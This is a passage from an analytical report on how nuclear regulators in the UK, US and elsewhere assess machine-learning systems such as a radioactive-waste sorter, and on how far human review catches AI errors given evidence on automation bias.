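The regulators do not say how to measure the risk in each region, and it may not be obvious which region a system belongs in. In their example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Although the turbine is not a safety system, poorer maintenance could make it shut down unexpectedly more often, which would shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems.

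Since nobody can put a reliable number on the model's own failures, the regulators suggest that the design of the whole system may have to provide the confidence. Their advice would affect the sorter in several ways:

- Simplicity: if a gamma detector alone can find the springs quickly enough, the site may not need a model.
- Modular design: one module recognises springs, and a separate rule chooses the container. If a spring ends up in the wrong place, staff can find out which part failed.
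- Limits enforced by conventional systems: a fixed dose-rate alarm stops any container that is too radioactive, whatever the model's output.
- Diverse backups: a second check uses radiation instead of appearance, so dirt on the camera does not affect both.
- Monitoring: staff track the model's error rate and look for changes in the incoming pictures.

Monitoring the photographs is much easier than monitoring the model's errors. Software can detect that this month's photographs are darker than last month's without identifying what they show. To find out whether the model now misses more springs, staff need to identify some of the pieces by another method.

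The paper's disclaimer says that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and if one of the three regulators accepts a use, the others may still want to assess it themselves. An operator can use the paper to plan its case but can't offer compliance with it as proof that a model is good enough.

### Using the model so that less depends on it

The site could use its model in three ways. It could use the model to order the queue, so that a gamma detector checks likely springs first but still checks every piece. It could accept the model's category only if the detector reading matches it. Or it could rely on the model's category alone. Suppose the detector misses 1% of springs, and the model and the detector miss different ones.

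| Role of the model | Springs reaching low-level containers, per 10,000, if the model finds 80% | If the model finds 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the queue, and the detector decides | 100 | 100 |
| Proposes a category, and a piece counts as low-level only if the detector agrees | 20 | 1 |
| Decides alone | 2,000 | 100 |

If the model only sets the order in which pieces are measured, a poor model wastes time but lets no extra springs through. The site needs little evidence about the model's miss rate, but it needs evidence that every piece reaches the detector. If staff run out of time and send the unmeasured pieces at the end of the queue to a low-level container, they are in effect relying on the model to classify those pieces.

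A model needs much less testing if a detector has to confirm its results. To keep the overall miss rate below 1 in 10,000, each method has to miss fewer than 1 in 100. Showing this for each method takes 299 springs without a miss, compared with about 30,000 for a model used alone. The combined claim is slightly weaker, because 95% confidence in each result gives only about 90% confidence in both.

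The gain also depends on the two methods missing different springs. A steel plate lying on a spring would hide it from the camera and absorb some of its gamma rays. If ten springs in every 10,000 lie under such plates and both methods miss them, those ten will get through however well the model does on the rest. Spreading the scrap in a single layer would then improve safety more than a better model would.

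In the waste-sorting proposal from ONR's trial, a model identifies certain items by sight, and a gamma detector that does not use AI then checks their radioactivity. The model currently detects about 80% of these items, and the aim is to sort faster while keeping the manual process's record of zero errors. If the detector measures only the items the model picks out, it can catch false alarms but not the roughly 20% of items that the model misses. The site would need another check on the remaining waste, such as measuring each full container, though the scrap could shield radiation from a missed item.

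Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk of an AI system by how much its failures could affect safety and whether people or simple monitors would notice them. If the effect could be minor, the risk is low when failures would be noticed and medium when they would not. If the effect could be significant, the ratings are medium and high. A spring in a sealed container may go unnoticed for decades. The *Route Map* rates advisory systems as generally low risk, except when their advice could mislead staff about critical decisions.

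Limits on a model can also remove much of its benefit. If the site measures every piece slowly enough to be certain, the model saves no time. If several sites install copies of the same model, they may all miss the same design of spring, so its use at many sites is weak evidence that it is safe.

A site could start with the most cautious design and use it to collect evidence. While the detector measures every piece, staff can record what the model would have decided, so that each spring tests the model. About ten of the 2,000 pieces processed each day would be springs, so the site would reach 299 springs in about six weeks. That would be enough to consider using the model alongside the detector to make decisions, but justifying the model's use alone at the 1-in-10,000 level would take 12 years. Springs that both methods missed would not appear in the records, so staff would have to examine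 some pieces by hand. ONR similarly recommends starting with stricter controls and relaxing them somewhat as experience grows, and it advises operators to design their facilities with enough flexibility to do this.

### The British trials

ONR and the Environment Agency held their first trial in 2023. According to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023), it covered a robotically operated glovebox (a sealed enclosure for handling hazardous material) and using AI to support or challenge claims about structural integrity. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators' conclusion that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for judging AI.

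ONR (2026) announced the results of the second trial in May, after seven months of work. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is only a modest endorsement, because they worked from limited information and the report is not a formal regulatory position. Whether the uses can meet safety and environmental requirements will depend on their detailed design. The trial still drew on more information than the published safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries that Verma and Williams (2025) cited, which dealt with hypothetical systems.

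In the weld proposal, a first model would separate radiographs with defects from those without, and a second would decide which defects were acceptable. A radiographer would review every film the models flagged as unacceptable, but only a sample of the films they cleared. Suppose 200 of 10,000 films show unacceptable defects and the models find 90% of them, as the target requires. The models would clear the other 20 by mistake, and a radiographer who rechecked 5% of the cleared films would see about one of those 20.

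The companies also trained and tested the models only on images of weld defects, so the tests can show how well the models find defects but not how often they raise false alarms on sound welds. The time saved by the system would depend on how often it raised false alarms. The companies put the potential benefit at about £20 million for a typical new power station.

Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of its research plan for regulating and deploying ML. Adelard wants a survey of how companies intend to use ML, followed by work on turning general principles such as transparency into specific claims, each with the evidence needed to support it.

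The British trial drew on the IAEA's published guide to deploying AI in the nuclear power industry. In April 2026 the IAEA was still preparing a technical document on the safety and security implications. ONR chairs that work.

### The gaps in American guidance

The Southwest Research Institute, an independent research organisation, wrote the assessment that the NRC published in October 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It judged the framework generally sufficient, but found potential gaps in 71 of more than 500 regulatory guides. These are listed in eight groups by Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a presentation by an NRC data scientist:

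- actions that a guide implies a person will carry out
- special computations
- testing before start-up that may omit AI
- conditions for people in rooms where a system runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- other matters, including training and human factors

A testing schedule written for a gamma detector could leave a model unchecked for months. A detector changes gradually, so a site can recalibrate it at fixed intervals. A frozen model does not change, but it can suddenly become unsuitable when a different kind of waste arrives.

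The institute made six recommendations. Four were for new guidance on data quality, testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations and predictions. The other two were to learn from other federal agencies and to run a pilot on a technology that the industry is likely to use. Guidance on rare events would be especially useful for the sorter, because springs are rare and it should miss very few of them.

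Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported in February that the agency was looking at more concise requirements for AI, although Dennis considered the current regulations fairly flexible. By September, a working group had compared nine options. It preferred various forms of guidance, including a universal guide on AI, to writing new regulations, relying on general AI standards, revising the existing guides one at a time or leaving everything unchanged.

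Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to tell whether a submission is complete. An applicant might test its sorter on 300 springs and learn only during the review that the NRC expected 3,000. In November 2026 the NRC still described the assessment as a foundation for future work, including possible updates to guidance.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

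Nuclear operators already have detailed software standards, such as IEC 60880, which covers software that performs the most important safety functions in a nuclear power plant. The three regulators recommend starting from such standards and identifying where they don't fit AI, because they don't expect agreed AI standards for the nuclear sector soon.

General AI standards exist, but they address different questions. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate under it would be evidence about the company's procedures, not about how many springs the sorter misses. ISO/IEC 5469 covers AI in functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment working correctly, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Adelard concludes that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for judging whether a system is suitable. ONR thinks that, in the near term,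 each application will probably need its own framework of evidence, in proportion to the system's role and the risk it adds. ONR's trial also drew on a University of York method developed for ML in autonomous systems such as vehicles.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines partly through a list of uses. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the Act could apply to some systems at a nuclear power station. The list does not mention radioactive waste, nuclear material accounting or the licensing of nuclear facilities, so it probably would not make the sorter high-risk, though other parts of the Act might still apply.

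For listed uses, the Act allows exemptions for some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This resembles the distinction between a model that orders a queue and one that makes the decisions. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no general limit on how often they may fail. For a nuclear system within its scope, the operator and the nuclear regulator would still have to agree on how many missed springs are acceptable and how many tests are needed to show that the system meets that limit.

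## What human oversight can and cannot catch

Developers and regulators often respond to doubts about a model by promising a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and a person is much more likely to catch a mistake in some than in others.

### Three arrangements with one name

In assisted judgement, a person consults the model and makes the decision. In approval, the model proposes an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. In review by exception, a person sees only the cases that software flags.

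| | Assisted judgement | Approval | Review by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing material | An analyst evaluates every balance and uses the model to find unusual signals | The model attributes an alarm to a faulty sensor, and the analyst confirms it | The analyst looks at the data only when the model raises an alarm |
| Waste category | A technician decides from the detector reading and the item's history, and the model names the object | The model proposes "low-level", and the technician confirms it | The technician sees only objects that the model cannot recognise |
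| Safety-analysis chapter | An engineer writes the chapter and asks an LLM to look for gaps | An LLM writes the chapter, and the engineer approves it | The engineer reads only the sentences that software marks as poorly supported |

An analyst who waits for an alarm cannot find a loss that the model missed; finding it requires evaluating every balance. If software flags 60% of errors and an analyst who reviews only those flags recognises 95% of them, 57% of all errors are caught (0.60 × 0.95). A perfect reviewer would raise that only to 60%.

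A person who approves each output sees every case but may not notice what is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, distinguishes omissions from errors in a draft, such as a misquoted source, which a reviewer can check against the record. Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so the paper argues that a reviewer can find one only by redoing the work. That claim is too strong for nuclear documents, because official guidance lists the topics an application must cover, and a reviewer can see when one is missing. It does hold for a hazard peculiar to one design, which no standard list includes.

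An oversight arrangement can also change without anyone deciding that it should. A technician who is supposed to judge from the detector reading may start confirming whatever the screen shows after a thousand of the model's proposals have been correct.

### What a real check requires

A signature on a model's output is evidence of a check only if five conditions hold:

- Competence: the reviewer could reach the answer without the model. An analyst has to know, for instance, that a drifting level gauge can look like a loss.
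- Time: an engineer who has one working day for a 208-page draft has little more than two minutes a page.
- Access to the source evidence: a technician who sees only the words "low-level" cannot check them without the detector reading and the item's history.
- Authority to reject: the reviewer's refusal stops the drum, the accounts or the application. Employees at Los Alamos raised concerns before the drum ruptured in New Mexico, but managers did not properly resolve them.
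- No penalty for delay: a reviewer who holds up a submission does not suffer for it.

The public assurances cover only some of the conditions for effective human review. Jackson Harter, an Idaho scientist, estimated that AI gets an expert 70% to 90% of the way, Cowboy State Daily reported in October 2026. That estimate assumes a competent reviewer, but in the published remarks Harter does not mention the reviewer's authority or what happens if the review takes too long. If 90% of a 208-page draft is right, about 21 pages are wrong, and the expert has to check all 208 to find them.

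Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a University of Wyoming chemist who works with the laboratory on heat flow in nuclear fuel, told the same newspaper that her group tests its AI tools on calculations for which it already knows the answers. This is a useful check for established calculations, but nobody has a similar set of known answers for the hazards of a new reactor.

According to FedScoop, Nicholas Buggs of the NRC described validation as making sure that the output is what staff expect. Someone who compares output with expectations will catch a strange answer but may accept a wrong one that looks normal, such as a leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500. The agency has also lost senior staff, which reduces the expertise available to check output, and its 18-month limit on reviews discourages delay.

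A joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) warns that people may assume the machine is always correct, so that verification is "effectively bypassed" and the person is no longer an effective backup. It suggests that systems display their uncertainty and raise an alarm when their performance becomes questionable.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies how people and technology work together in nuclear plants. He expects oversight to be easier outside the control room because people have more time there to think through the implications. Accounting, waste sorting and licensing mostly happen outside the control room, but their reviewers will have that time only if managers do not count it as time saved by AI.

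### Experiments with wrong advice

Medical researchers have run many of the recent experiments on automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

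The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In another study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

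A larger experiment at Ohio State University had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rate their concern about patients from 0 to 10, with and without an algorithm's prediction of an emergency. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. A decline that large presumably means that participants became more concerned about the stable patients than about those in danger. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant patient data, which did not support the wrong prediction, but the notes had very little influence.

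AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that AI seemed to change how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not blame laziness. If they are right, telling reviewers to try harder will not help much.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

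*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports milder results. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images on their own, then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed a right judgement to a wrong one 38 times (7%) and a wrong judgement to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Supervision can also work well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical LLM's responses. Supervising cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from the same year in which clinicians with LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone at several diagnostic tasks, although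 the effects varied a lot and publication bias was a substantial risk.

### How far this applies to nuclear specialists

There is almost no direct evidence from the nuclear sector. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 human-factors papers for Idaho National Laboratory and concluded that nobody had studied how the risks particular to nuclear plants affect trust in LLMs. They were extending their experiments to compare university students with laboratory employees.

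Nuclear specialists may well do better than the average participant in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and an incentive to finish quickly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Those cadets were still in training, and the results for radiologists show that even long experience may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

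The experiments also differ from nuclear work in ways that could make human oversight there either more or less effective. A physician in the Pakistani trial worked alone and had about 12 minutes per case, while a licensing reviewer may have weeks and several colleagues. But the planted errors affected half of that physician's cases. If a waste-sorting model is wrong once in a thousand items, the technician gets far fewer reminders that it can be wrong.

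Making a diagnosis is like assigning a waste category or identifying the cause of an alarm, because the person has to choose one answer. Checking a chapter with a thousand figures is a less similar task, and the closest evidence on how well people do it concerns short medical documents. *For the record*, a review, cites a finding that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But people checking a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said, while an engineer checking a safety analysis seldom has one original to compare it with. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

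*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a study in which three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content and rated the quality close to their own, but reported no significant time savings because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. The study was small, but the same would apply to an engineer who has to sign a safety analysis.

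### How a better draft can produce a worse document

Suppose people write a chapter with 20 errors and a reviewer finds 90% of them, leaving two. An LLM writes the same chapter with only 10 errors, but the reviewer has come to trust it and finds 70% of them, leaving three. The final chapter then has more errors even though the LLM's draft had fewer. The reviewer would have to find more than 80% of the errors in the LLM's draft to leave fewer than two.

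How often reviewers find errors helps explain the lapse. In a 200-page chapter, the reviewer of the human draft finds 18 errors, or one every 11 pages. The reviewer of the LLM's draft finds seven, or one every 29 pages, and so has less reason to stay suspicious.

The company's records would also be misleading. They would show 18 corrections for the human draft and seven for the LLM's, but not the errors that remain. A manager who counted corrections would conclude that the tool was working and might allow less time for the next review.

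*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much a reviewer's expectations matter. The reviewers appear to have been LLMs themselves, so the results are only suggestive for people. When the researchers told them the drafter was wrong 3% of the time, although the true rate was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When given the true rate, they looked something up in all 40. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs in the misinformed group and in none of the others. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later, assuming that each error that got through wasted ten hours.

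If the LLM instead made only five errors and the reviewer still found 70% of them, an average of 1.5 would remain, fewer than in the human draft. The number of remaining errors also doesn't measure their severity, since one wrong temperature limit can matter more than ten wrong dates.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

In the example, a manager could measure the reviewer's vigilance directly by adding 20 known errors to a copy of the LLM's chapter before the review. If the reviewer finds 14 of them, the detection rate is about 70%. The seven real errors found in the same review would then suggest 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 real errors in total, with three still in the text. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between one and eight real errors. Planting 100 errors across several chapters would give a much more precise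 estimate.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers caught 89% of wrong figures taken from another company, which left a duplicate number in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. To test AI reviewers, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, so a test should include deleted passages as well as altered figures.

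Bye suggests a similar approach for control rooms, though he calls it a "wild idea". A system would randomly mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. False advice about a running reactor would be dangerous unless another safeguard caught it. Using a copy of an old document or recorded plant data avoids that problem.

Another remedy is to have people judge before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It did not always prevent it, as the experts who estimated tumour cells had judged first and still changed 38 right answers to wrong ones. For a waste item, the screen could hide the model's category until the technician has entered one. An engineer can't write a whole chapter before reading the LLM's version, but could spend an hour listing the main hazards, limits and safety systems it should cover. The list would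 also help the engineer notice if the LLM had left out one of those hazards.

In review by exception, where people check only the cases that software flags, someone also has to sample the cases it did not flag. If 1% of waste items are in the wrong category, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling requires a defined set of items, each with a right answer, such as drums or alarms. It works less well for a chapter generated by an LLM, because a sample of its sentences cannot include anything the LLM left out.

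Links to sources help if they make checking quick. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an algorithm more as checking gets harder. A link should therefore open the exact passage rather than a 300-page report. But the notes in the Ohio State experiment show that people may ignore evidence right in front of them, and if a value is genuine but outdated, a link to its source will seem to confirm it.

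One trial gives some support for warnings on individual cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different LLMs. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers tested both signals together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light could also show green for any mistake that the LLMs share.

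Many organisations would ask reviewers to record a reason whenever they override a model. Such records can reveal recurring faults, but requiring them could worsen over-reliance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. If technicians must write a paragraph to reject a model's waste category but can accept it with one click, they will accept more when they are tired. Asking for a short reason in both cases, at least for decisions that matter, would remove that bias, though none of the trials described here tested this.

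### Who is responsible

A licensee that uses a model is still legally responsible for its accounts, its waste and its safety case, and CNSC, ONR and NRC state that it must show that it controls the risks adequately. A contract with the developer may determine who pays for a faulty model, but the licensee is still accountable to the regulator. The regulator is responsible for its decision to grant a licence, even if an LLM summarised the application.

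The individual reviewer's responsibility is less clear. Harter holds the expert responsible, and engineers answer to their employers for what they sign. The three regulators note that once a machine makes decisions, the person "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, which could affect the licensing of reactor operators, for example. If a company gives an engineer one day to approve 208 pages, the engineer can be blamed for errors, but the review provides very little protection against them. After an error, investigators should therefore ask whether the reviewer had the time, evidence and authority to catch it.

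### What happens to the reviewers' skills

Today's reviewers learned to recognise a bad safety analysis largely by writing safety analyses and having colleagues correct them. When people only approve a system's work or review exceptions, junior staff may never do the underlying work. If engineers also come to understand a plant by writing documents about it, junior staff would miss that understanding too. Bye asks whether a generation that has only monitored and reviewed will still be able to step in, or even to review.

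The evidence that relying on AI erodes people's skills is still thin and comes mostly from education. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in exams without it. Nobody would have seen the deficit while the AI was available. For medical training, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds that warnings about skill loss come mainly from opinion papers and surveys. No study appears to have followed nuclear engineers for long enough to measure a loss of skill.

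Junior staff also have the most to gain from using the tools. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased. An employer that looked only at this year's output would give the tools to junior staff, who are least able to check them and most need the practice.

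De Sousa Oliveira does not want students to use AI for calculations they are still learning. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, but staff can hold a qualification long after they stop practising. A company that produces ten safety-analysis chapters a year could instead have junior engineers write two of them without an LLM. The same reviewers could then check all ten, with errors planted in each. The juniors would get practice, and the company would find out whether its reviewers are less watchful with the LLM's drafts.
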